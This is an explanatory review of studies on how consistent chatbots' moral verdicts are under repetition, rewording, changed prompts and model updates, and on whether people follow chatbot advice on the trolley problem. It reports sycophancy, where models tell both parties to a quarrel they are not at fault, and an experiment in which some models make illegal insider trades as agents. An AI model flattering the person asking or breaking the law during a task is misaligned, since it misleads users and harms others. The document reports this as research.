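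As in the exam example, a floor of this kind is too high, because three runs have more chances to disagree than a single altered post has to change the verdict. If there are two possible verdicts and p is the probability of one of them, the flip rate we should expect when nothing has changed is

expected flip rate = share of posts on which three runs disagree × (1 + 4p(1 − p)) / 3

The last factor is one third if the model nearly always gives the same verdict and two thirds if its verdicts are evenly split. With a floor of 8.3%, chance alone would therefore produce a flip rate of only 2.8% to 5.5%, so surface edits probably change a few verdicts in every hundred. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, where chance would produce at most 2.6% and the measured rate was 7.3%. For DeepSeek, chance alone could explain the whole 8.2%.

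Some of the surface edits may also have mattered morally. In a post about body image, for example, Gemini removed the sentence giving the narrator's height and weight.

Retelling a story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, far above any reasonable baseline. Third-person retellings changed 27.3%, and first-person ones 21.3%. The models moved away from blaming one side and toward blaming both or neither. Slightly more than half of the changes, or about 13% of all retellings, affected whether the models blamed the narrator.

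The change of narrator may not explain all of the 24.3%, because the instructions changed too. For the original posts, the models had to act as judges on "Am I the Asshole" and choose one of the forum's labels. For the retold versions, they got different instructions and more neutral labels, such as "At_Fault". Changing the instructions can alter many verdicts by itself, so the figure is best read as the combined effect of a new narrator and a new answer format.

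The retellings also made the models' explanations sound more confident, but the effect was tiny. In third-person retellings, the number of confident words minus the number of hedging words rose by 0.08 per 100 words, or about one word in 1,200.

Persuasive cues are different because some add relevant information about the narrator. Saying that most people disapproved had the largest effect, raising the share of "narrator at fault" verdicts by 4.3 percentage points.

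Across the three cues meant to help the narrator, 1,404 verdicts changed from not blaming the narrator to blaming them, and 938 changed the other way. Self-justification raised the share of "narrator at fault" verdicts by 1.9 percentage points. At least in this test, users could not reliably win approval by adding a sentence in their own favor.

### A cup of tea

One post shows how this can happen. The narrator has been with his girlfriend for three years and has often seen her suffer severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. One day, while he is making himself tea, she asks for an Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her to reconsider. She is upset because she feels judged and thinks she could no longer come to him if the tea made her anxious. He knows she is an adult who can make her own decisions, and asks whether he was wrong to question this one.

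Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. After Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him. Claude's explanation described him as "paternalistic", and Qwen's as "judgmental and unsupportive". Across all the altered versions of this post, 26 verdicts changed, 24 of them from not blaming the narrator to blaming him.

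Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the two versions as factually identical. He did the same thing in the kitchen in both, so the verdict should not change if the question is only whether he should have questioned her choice. But the edit also removed his doubt, and a friend who heard the second version might reasonably suspect that he had been pushier than he admits. The case shows that editing one sentence can reverse a verdict, but not that the reversal was arbitrary.

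### Which dilemmas are unstable

The tea case is typical in that the models started from "no one at fault". Verdicts that divide the blame or assign none changed most often when the post was altered:

| Original verdict | Share that changed |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| All at fault | 50.6% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Other party at fault | 8.9% |

The order of the rates in the table is more reliable than the rates themselves. The paper also gives a rate of 30.2% for "no one at fault". And the table's rates don't match the overall rate for the altered posts, which was 12.4%. Since "other party at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, the table's rates would average at least 18%.

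No-fault verdicts probably change more often because models usually give them when both sides have a reasonable case, so a small change is enough to shift the blame onto one side. When one person is clearly at fault, the same change makes little difference.

Posts that got different verdicts from the same model on repeated runs were also more likely to get a new verdict after an alteration. The correlation is 0.37 to 0.71 in the paper's abstract, depending on the model, but 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek in the main text. The lower, main-text figures are better to use because they come from a calculation that used runs 2 to 15 to measure entropy (how much the verdicts varied) and run 1 as the baseline for counting changed verdicts, so a single odd run could not raise both numbers.

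A correlation of 0.23 is weak, but alterations still change considerably more verdicts on unstable posts than on stable ones. The researchers' statistical model predicts that an alteration will change 15% to 25% of verdicts on posts with an entropy of 0.05, and 35% to 55% at an entropy of 0.4, which is roughly a two-to-one split between two verdicts. Someone who gets two different answers to the same question therefore has good reason to think that rewording it could change the answer too.

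### Changing the instructions

To test whether the way they asked affected the verdicts, the researchers asked for verdicts on 1,200 original and altered posts in three new ways. In the first, the model had to explain its view before giving a verdict instead of afterwards. In the second, the instructions moved from the user's message to the system prompt. In the third, the model received only the post, with no instructions.

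On the unaltered posts, each of the first two changes produced a different verdict in about 23% of cases. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on repeated runs but the most sensitive to the position of the instructions, which changed its verdict in 39% of cases. The researchers call the instructions identical, but the prompts they print also differ somewhat in wording. A model's verdicts can therefore be very stable under one prompt and still depend heavily on which prompt a developer chooses.

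Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than anything else they tested. This may be true, but the percentages are not directly comparable. The researchers chose the 1,200 posts so that each of the four main verdicts made up a quarter of the sample, which gave the verdicts that change most easily far more weight than they have among ordinary posts. With the usual share of "other party at fault" verdicts, the proportion of cases in which the four protocols did not all produce the same verdict would fall from about 71% to 58%. Each model's figure also rests on only 100 unaltered posts, so it could be off by up to 10 percentage points.

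The result for free-form advice matters most to ordinary users, who tell a chatbot their story without asking it to pick from five labels. The models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases under the original instructions, but in only 9.2% when they received just the post. Most answers offered support and practical suggestions. Verdicts switched from blaming the narrator to clearing them in 775 cases, and the other way in 100.

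The 55% flip rate for free-form advice overstates how often the verdicts contradict each other. Up to 21 of the 55 percentage points could come from answers that gave no verdict, and some of the rest could come from errors in sorting the answers. The sorting was much more reliable on whether an answer blamed the narrator, so the drop in blame is probably real. A chatbot can therefore seem fairly strict in a test with fixed labels but hardly ever tell its users they were in the wrong.

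### Models that reason before answering

Models that reason at length before they answer might depend less on the instructions. The researchers gave four such models the same 1,200 posts, using the three protocols that ask for a label.

| Same verdict under all three protocols | Reasoning model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, with and without reasoning | 69.2% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | 61.3% | 58.6% |
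| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 59.6% |
| o3-mini and GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 58.9% |

Only the first two rows compare closely related models, and the gain in those rows is less than 3 points. OpenAI's o3-mini did much better than GPT-4.1, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to reasoning.

The written deliberations help explain why reasoning changed so little. Some include second thoughts, in which the model checks its first impression or makes the case for the other side. Verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time on posts that led to second thoughts under all three protocols, compared with 76.2% on posts that led to none. Hard dilemmas probably cause both the second thoughts and the disagreement, and longer deliberation doesn't make the opposing sides less evenly matched.

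### Repeated runs in other studies

When newer models have to give a rating, their answers can vary more than the Reddit results suggest. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran some models with reasoning both on and off, which made 19 setups in total. The models read about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has damaged their own health, for instance by smoking or drinking. They then rated how responsible that patient was, in ten separate sessions per case at temperature 1.

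A typical model gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of sessions, depending on the question. At 63%, two users will get different ratings at least 47% of the time. But the scales had five or seven points, so a change from "agree" to "somewhat agree" counts as a different rating.

The models' answers were much more consistent on who should get the kidney. Most setups answered, in nearly every session, that the recipient should be chosen at random. So a model's judgments of how much blame someone deserves can vary while its practical advice stays the same.

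In one experiment on AI agents' decisions, Libert and colleagues gave seven models the chance to trade illegally on inside information. They ran the same scenario in batches of 300 at a fixed temperature, and the share of runs with an illegal trade varied by 3 to 10 percentage points across six batches.

Those points describe a rate over hundreds of runs, not how often a single verdict changes. Chance could also explain most of them. The highest and lowest rates among six such batches will typically differ by about 7 points if a model makes the trade half the time, and by about 3 points if it makes the trade 5% of the time.

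Even without random draws, at temperature 0, DeepSeek V3.1 made the trade in 16 of its 300 runs (5.3%) and Qwen3 235B in 1.7%. The small variations that remain at temperature 0 can therefore change what a model does as well as how it words an answer. Random draws had a much larger effect, raising DeepSeek's rate to 53.3% at temperature 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B did not make the trade at any temperature.

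How consistent a model is also depends on the dilemma. In the main experiment by Libert and colleagues, several models made the same decision almost every time in the chemical leak case. In another scenario, a customer asks a financial company's agent how it handles personal data, and the agent has instructions to send a link instead of answering. Six of the nine models answered the customer about half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered almost every time. These rates are averaged over five wordings of the scenario, so differences in wording may explain some of the six models' inconsistency.

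There is little evidence on the latest models, and there seem to be no published figures on how often GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 give the same verdict on a repeated run. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, but it mainly studies the form of the question. Its newest models were not the most consistent across different forms.

### When the model itself changes

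Switching to a different model changes more verdicts than repeating a question does. Any two of the four models in the Reddit study agreed on 63% to 77% of the posts. When a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, the verdicts users get can change in a similar way, even though the users didn't choose to switch.

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared two OpenAI models released in 2024, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-mini. They asked each model about the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem, 1,000 times per version. They used the same wording every time and required the model to answer "yes" or "no" and give the number of people who would die.

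| Should I sacrifice the one person? | Yes | No | Evasive answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Bridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Bridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

When asked whether to push the stranger off the bridge, GPT-4o never answered "yes," but that was o1-mini's most common answer.

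Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that some of the extra reasoning in o1-mini, the newer model, went toward making its answers more stable. This fits the results for the switch version but not the bridge version. In the switch version, two users of GPT-4o would have received a "yes" and a "no" 25% of the time, while two users of o1-mini never would have. In the bridge version, two users of o1-mini would have received one of each 16% of the time, while two users of GPT-4o never would have.

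The researchers also see a shift toward utilitarian answers. Both dilemmas support that for these two models, but one prompt per dilemma is too few to establish a trend. The comparison also doesn't show whether the reasoning caused the shift, since the models differ in other ways. It does show that test results for one version may be a poor guide to how the next will answer.

### How consistent people are

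People change their moral judgments too, even within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked volunteers which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past drinking. Six of the cases came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the details and the position of the patients so that volunteers would not recognize the repeated cases.

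The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their own most common choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. At those rates, two answers from the same person would differ up to 11% of the time on the most stable case and up to 32% on the least stable one.

By this measure, the models in the Reddit study were at least as consistent as people, since their repeated verdicts differed only about 3% to 9% of the time. The comparison is rough because many Reddit posts have an obvious culprit, while some of the kidney cases were designed to be hard. The volunteers also saw the details in a new order each time, whereas the models received identical text. But Keswani and colleagues excluded everyone who failed an attention check, so people in general may be less consistent than their volunteers. The kidney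 study did not retell any cases, so there is no human figure to compare with the 24.3% for a changed point of view.

People and models were inconsistent on similar kinds of cases. The volunteers changed their choice more often on cases they found difficult, and those who weighed more of the patients' characteristics were less consistent. But some of their changes may have been improvements. As the sessions went on, many relied more heavily on the one or two characteristics they cared about most. The researchers can't tell whether these people were getting tired or working out what they believed. A chatbot can't work out its beliefs over repeated runs, because each run starts without any memory of the last.

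## How the form of the question and the asker's side change the verdict

In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. They could ask a chatbot whether to leave the call and help, or whether to stay on it. Both questions are about the same choice, so a consistent adviser would answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Chatbots often answer "no" to both, so they advise against whichever option the user asks about.

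In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with human volunteers. In the first experiment, 285 Americans and the four models judged 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as saving water in a drought. The second experiment used logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas and had 474 new volunteers. The third used everyday conflicts adapted from r/AmItheAsshole and had 491 volunteers.

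The models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did, including in questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

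Most of the models also leaned toward the answer "no" itself. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, names GPT-4o as the exception. When the researchers reversed a question, people's support for the same course of action changed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the models' support changed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. At the upper end, a user who asks whether to do something and another who asks whether not to do it will get incompatible advice at least a third of the time.

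The preference for inaction and the preference for answering "no" can reinforce or counteract each other. If the user asks "Do I leave?", both favor "no". If the user asks "Do I stay?", the preference for inaction favors "yes", but the preference for "no" favors an answer that means leaving.

A fourth experiment looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the version trained to be a chatbot had strong biases, while the version trained only to continue text and the one trained further on data from psychology experiments did not. The experiment tested only one family of models, but chatbot training is a plausible cause. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of individual answers, and a rater who sees one answer can't tell that the chatbot would give the same answer to the opposite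 question.

A "no" can still have several causes. The model may be inclined to reject whatever it is asked about, or it may favor the word "no" or the last option listed, which is "no" in the usual "yes or no" instruction. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

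### Separating the model's view from a pull toward "no"

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang of Princeton University tries to tell these causes apart. Huang used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The study tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some with several amounts of reasoning, and collected 1.35 million answers across 23 setups. The main comparisons cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

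In each dilemma, one option serves the greater good and the other follows a moral rule. The basic test asks about the greater-good option twice, once with "Do you APPROVE" and once with "Do you OPPOSE". Let p₊ be the share of runs that favor the option when this takes a "yes", and p₋ the share when it takes a "no". Huang then calculates two scores:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first score, z, estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the option) to 1 (always for it). The second, b, measures the bias, from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes").

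| "Do you approve?" | "Do you oppose?" | p₊ | p₋ | Stance z | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "Yes" in 30% of runs | "No" in 90% of runs | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The model in the last row slightly favors the option, but someone who only asked whether it approves would conclude that it is against.

Huang asked both questions again with "no" printed before "yes" to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. A bias toward the word "no" stays the same when the order changes, but a bias toward the last option reverses. Half the sum of the bias scores from the two orders is therefore the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of the position.

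Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias of any setup, −0.91 with "yes" printed first. It contradicted itself on at least nine in ten pairs of questions. The word accounts for −0.70 of the bias and the position for −0.21, so the bias was still −0.49 when "no" came first. The exact size is uncertain because only 43% of the planned sets of four matching answers were complete and readable.

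In a yes-no question the word and the verdict always go together, so changing the order cannot show whether a model favors the word "no" or tends to reject things. Huang therefore had the models answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, then swapped the letters and varied their order. Some models still favored whichever letter meant "yes", both when asked if they approved and when asked if they opposed. Neither the letter nor its position can explain this preference, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

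| | Bias with "yes" first | Due to the word | Due to the position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The verdict attachment of the two Claude models could be zero, so their "no" answers are very weak evidence of whether they tend to reject proposals. GPT-5.6-Luna looks unbiased on ordinary yes-no questions. But when letters stood for the answers, it favored the same option 42 percentage points more often if the letter for "yes" expressed that option. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a weaker form of the same pattern, with a verdict attachment of about 0.3.

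Luna's bias also appeared with numbers, symbols and other labels, in all 15 of Huang's tests. But it depended heavily on the question. When Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two fully reworded questions, the bias fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and could have been zero. Someone who asks Luna a plain yes-no question may never encounter it. The bias matters more to developers who make a model answer in codes.

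Reasoning before the answer reduced some of the biases. Sonnet 4.5's overall bias moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's verdict attachment fell to 0.22 at high reasoning effort. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, long reasoning almost removed the effect of position but did not remove the effect of the word.

### Why the bias appears on close calls

Huang also measured each model's stance by asking it to rate how acceptable each option was, instead of asking yes-no questions. The rating question had 24 versions, which differed in wording, scale length and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". The stance, θ, is the average rating of the greater-good option minus the average rating of the alternative, scaled to run from −1 to 1. If the greater-good option averages 7 out of 10 and the alternative averages 4, θ is 0.3.

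The form of the question made the most difference when θ was close to zero, where the model rated both options about equally. Huang describes this with a pair of curves:

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

Here m is how far the form of the question shifts the model, and s is how gradually its verdict changes as its stance changes, so a model with a low s is decisive.

Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is indifferent between the options, it will favor the greater-good option in 73% of runs with one form of the question and in 27% with the other. If its stance is 0.8, the same shift only changes the share from 95% to 99%.

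A model can therefore seem unbiased just because it was near its tipping point on few of the dilemmas. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near its tipping point on 17 of the 18 and still barely shifted, so it is probably resistant to this kind of rewording. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but it was near its tipping point on only three dilemmas, and its fitted curves suggest a considerable bias toward "no".

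Decisiveness is distinct from low temperature, since s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every run used temperature 1. Decisiveness determines how far apart the model scores the answers for a given stance, while temperature only affects how the program then chooses between them. With a slight preference of 0.1 and no bias, a model with an s of 0.03 would choose the preferred option 97% of the time, and one with an s of 0.95 only 53% of the time. In an open model whose scores Huang could read directly, reasoning cut s in half while the temperature stayed at 1.

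### How much of the variation is chance

The models rated each version of the dilemmas several times, so Huang could compare the effect of repeating a question with the effect of rephrasing it. In the median setup, repetition accounted for 9.8% of the variation in ratings across equivalent forms, and rephrasing accounted for the rest. The share due to repetition was largest for Luna at low reasoning effort (27.9%) and very small for the Claude models without reasoning (0.8% to 4.5%). In 40% of cases, every repeat of a question produced the same rating, even though random sampling was on.

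The exact wording mattered most. The choice among asking whether an option is acceptable, whether it is right or whether one should choose it explained 44.6% of the variation between forms. The length of the scale explained only 2% to 3%.

These figures are for ratings, and the shares may differ for yes-no verdicts. They also seem to be based on ratings that Huang had averaged over four or five runs, which removes much of the random variation. If so, chance would account for about a third of the variation in single answers, and most users see only one answer.

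Even then, most of the inconsistency would come from the form of the question, so averaging many runs of the same prompt would not remove it.

### Answers without a fixed format

If the answer format causes much of the bias, one solution is to drop it. Huang told the models they had to decide and asked them to describe in their own words the single course of action they would take. A second model then classified each answer as favoring one option, the other, or neither.

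Two judge models from different companies both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the answer contained a decision, not which side it took. The recorded stances also matched the ratings closely, with a median correlation of 0.87.

The method may work less well for ordinary advice, because Huang's prompt required a decision, and the free-form answers in the Reddit study sometimes didn't include one.

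Asking for free-text answers also doesn't stop the model itself from changing. Between two rounds of Huang's data collection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing to respond to two dilemmas about a vet, although its name in the API had not changed. It rejected nearly all of 480 rating requests about these dilemmas when it ran without reasoning or with low effort, and none when it had a fixed budget for reasoning.

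The software between the user and the model can also affect the model's stance. Huang excluded an early set of answers from Gemini 3 Flash because the program that collected them had added text to the requests. On average, the stances in that set differed from those in answers to direct requests by 0.335, or about a sixth of the scale.

### When both sides of a quarrel ask

Two people in a quarrel may each ask a chatbot who is right, each telling the story from their own side. A chatbot that always agreed with the user would tell both of them they were right. Researchers call excessive agreement with the user, or flattery, "sycophancy".

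*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on Reddit posts in which the forum had blamed the narrator. On average, the models cleared the narrator in 42% of cases. When one narrator left bags of trash on a tree branch because the park had no bins, GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. A model with lenient standards for everyone would get the same result, so this alone doesn't show that the models favor whoever is asking. A later version of the paper also presented conflicts from both sides, and the models affirmed both parties in nearly half of cases.

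Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated this test in spring 2026 with newer models. They took 1,000 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the original narrator and paired each post with a version told by the other party, whereas the retellings in the Reddit study changed the narrative voice but kept the same main character. The models could answer only "YTA" or "NTA", the forum's labels for a narrator who is or isn't at fault. They sent every story through both the programming interface, which most studies use, and the app or website that ordinary people use.

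| Both parties told they were not at fault | Programming interface | Consumer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

For the three American models, the rate was roughly twice as high in the consumer version, possibly because companies add instructions there to make the chatbot warmer, but the experiment can't identify the cause. DeepSeek's rate was much lower in the consumer version. Klem and Peters suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may have played a part, but this is speculative and doesn't explain why the company's model did so much worse through the programming interface. Most other measurements of moral consistency come from programming interfaces, so they may not describe what users of the apps get.

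A model can clear both parties without contradicting itself. If its verdict is that no one was at fault, it has to answer "NTA" twice, because the test leaves out the label for that verdict. The forum blamed the other party in these conflicts, which makes this reading less likely, but the forum is not always right. The retelling can also change the case. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, the outing was a "much-needed night" with coworkers. The percentages are therefore best read as upper limits on how often the models contradicted themselves.

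*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) changes only the model's task, which avoids the problem of the retold story. Models that called an action wrong when they assessed it independently often left out that judgment when they replied to the person who had done it.

It is less clear which part of training causes this. Cheng and colleagues found that preference data, which companies use to teach models which answers people prefer, rewards sycophancy. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which follows small models through their training, points to an earlier stage. For SmolLM3, the share of replies that validated a narrator whom the forum had blamed rose from 4.7% to 62.0% when the model learned from example answers, then fell to 52.1% after training on preference data.

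Siding with the asker is a different problem from random variation. Klem and Peters ran every pair three times in the consumer versions and, for 91.4% of pairs, all three runs gave the same result on whether the model cleared both parties. If the models had tossed a coin for each verdict, they would have cleared both parties in 25% of conflicts, but all three results would have matched only 44% of the time. Temperature made little difference. At temperature 0 in the programming interface, the rates of clearing both parties were 10.0% for Gemini, 22.0% for Claude and 88.9% for DeepSeek.

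A chatbot that always sides with the asker would score perfectly on self-agreement, because it would tell each person in a dispute that they were right every time they asked. A chatbot whose verdicts varied at random would at least sometimes tell one of them that they were wrong.

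## Whether people follow a chatbot's advice on the trolley problem

A chatbot's contradictions would do little harm if people ignored its moral advice. On December 21, 2022, a week after collecting contradictory answers from ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether people follow its advice.

### The first experiment

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents online and paid each $1.25 for about five minutes. Each participant read either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley problem. They also read the transcript of a short conversation, rather than chatting with ChatGPT themselves. In the transcript, someone asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five and gets an answer arguing for or against. The participants then said whether they thought the sacrifice was right.

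Some participants learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others read the same answer but believed it came from a moral adviser. The study randomly assigned each participant to one of 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two sources and six answers.

At the end, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had given the advice and what it was. The analysis covers only the 767 people (41%) who got both right, or about 32 per condition.

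In the bridge case, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger when advice from ChatGPT favored the sacrifice, and 25% approved when it opposed the sacrifice. When the advice was attributed to a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. So the advice determined the majority view under both attributions. The researchers repeat these figures in a follow-up, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025).

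The difference between the two percentages is a simple measure of uptake, or how far people's judgments move toward the advice they get. Uptake was 38 percentage points for ChatGPT and 55 for the moral adviser. In the switch case, it was very roughly 25 to 30 points for both sources, judging by the test statistics. Ostermaier confirmed in an interview that the advice had more influence in the bridge case (Jørgensen, 2023, *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*).

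Krügel and colleagues conclude that the advice has almost the same effect whether or not people know it comes from a chatbot. That fits the switch case, but the bridge case supports it less well, because the gap between 38 and 55 points only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). People may well have given the advice somewhat less weight when they knew it came from a chatbot, but they certainly did not ignore it.

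### Whether participants knew the advice had influenced them

The researchers also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. Only 67% thought the same was true of the other participants, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Krügel and colleagues take these answers as signs of overconfidence.

The 80% who said they would have judged the same without advice could be right, even with an uptake of 38 points. An uptake of that size means that at least 38% of people would approve or disapprove of the push depending on which advice they got. Each would have had some opinion without advice, and since about half the participants received each kind, the advice would have matched that opinion about half the time. Only around 19% need to have judged differently because of ChatGPT's advice, so 81% could truthfully say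 that they would have judged the same without it. For the moral adviser, the share who judged differently would be at least 28%.

A better test is to compare how people thought they would have judged without advice. Because the advice was assigned at random, these hypothetical judgments should have been about the same in every group if people could correctly discount its influence. Instead, in both dilemmas and for both sources, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway. This difference was clearly smaller than the difference in actual judgments only for the moral adviser in the bridge case.

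The researchers conclude that participants had adopted ChatGPT's random stance as their own. Some may instead have wanted to appear consistent, since they had given their actual judgment moments earlier. Either way, people's own reports are a poor measure of whether a chatbot influenced them.

### Problems with the design

Every participant received advice, and none gave a judgment before reading it. The experiment can therefore show that opposite advice leads to different judgments, but not which advice caused the difference. Perhaps the argument for the sacrifice persuaded many people while the argument against it only confirmed what most already thought. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), the computational linguist Pablo Haya describes participants as changing their position after reading ChatGPT's arguments. Some probably did, but the study has no record of anyone's earlier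 position.

Other researchers have measured judgments before and after advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study with military cadets, the median score on a five-point scale rose from 2 to 3 after an adviser recommended minimizing deaths, and the shift was about the same for human and robot advisers. A before-and-after comparison alone cannot rule out that people simply reconsidered. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) addresses this with a control condition. Each of 53 people discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. Judgments changed only after the conversations meant to shift them, and the change lasted at least two weeks. However, those chatbots were instructed to persuade, unlike ChatGPT in 2022.

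Excluding 59% of the recruits is a more serious problem. Krügel and colleagues wanted to study people who had understood the advice and its source, and they set this rule before collecting the data. But the questionnaire in the preprint, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), shows that participants answered the questions checking their understanding after they made their judgment. Random assignment no longer ensures comparable groups if researchers then remove people for reasons that may depend on the treatment.

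An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the advice influences nobody, and 40% of people approve of the push. Half of them remember the advice, while the other half barely read it and later assume it agreed with their own view.

| Out of 100 people in each group | Advice for the push | Advice against the push |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the advice | 50, of whom 20 approve | 50, of whom 20 approve |
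| Guess correctly and stay in the analysis | 20, who all approve | 30, who all disapprove |
| Guess wrongly and drop out | 30 | 20 |
| Approval among those who stay | 40 of 70 (57%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

The analysis would show an uptake of 32 points even though the advice had no effect. The judgments that participants would supposedly have made without advice would also differ between the groups, although everyone who said the advice made no difference would be right.

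There is no evidence that participants guessed in this way, and some of the measured effect is probably real, because later experiments also found that advice changes moral judgments. But the true effect on the people the researchers recruited could be considerably smaller than 38 points.

The advice was also somewhat artificial. The researchers paired both versions of the trolley problem with ChatGPT's general answers, none of which replied to a question about pushing a stranger off a bridge. A chatbot that accepts sacrificing one person in general might well reject the push, so the bridge group may have read advice that ChatGPT would not have given for that case.

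The study used equal numbers of answers for each side, which is sensible in an experiment on influence but means it shows only that contradictions occur, not how often. The preprint describes ChatGPT as arguing "randomly" for or against, and Ostermaier told Jørgensen that users "could just as well toss a coin". Neither the preprint nor the published paper reports how many answers fell on each side, so the real split could have been 50/50 or 90/10.

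Finally, the participants judged one hypothetical case, in which a mistake would have had no consequences for them. People facing a real decision, such as whether to report a friend, have more reason to think for themselves, though they may also want advice more.

### Advice without an argument

ChatGPT backs its advice with fluent arguments, so participants might have been responding to those. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this in May 2023 with 1,269 participants. They posted the results in 2025 and published them in *AI and Ethics* in 2026 under the title *Justification optional*. Across eight conditions, the advice was for or against the sacrifice, came with or without an argument, and was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser.

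| Approved of the sacrifice | Advised for | Advised against | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **December 2022 (bridge case)** | | | |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| **May 2023** | | | |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
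| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Advice without an argument worked at least as well as advice with one. For ChatGPT, uptake was 11 points higher without the argument, but with about 160 people per condition, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

When the advice came with an argument, people followed ChatGPT's advice less often than the moral adviser's, by 17 points in the first experiment and 14 in the second. This is some evidence that people give advice less weight when it comes from a chatbot. But the gap was only 5 points when there was no argument, and ChatGPT's advice with an argument still changed the majority view.

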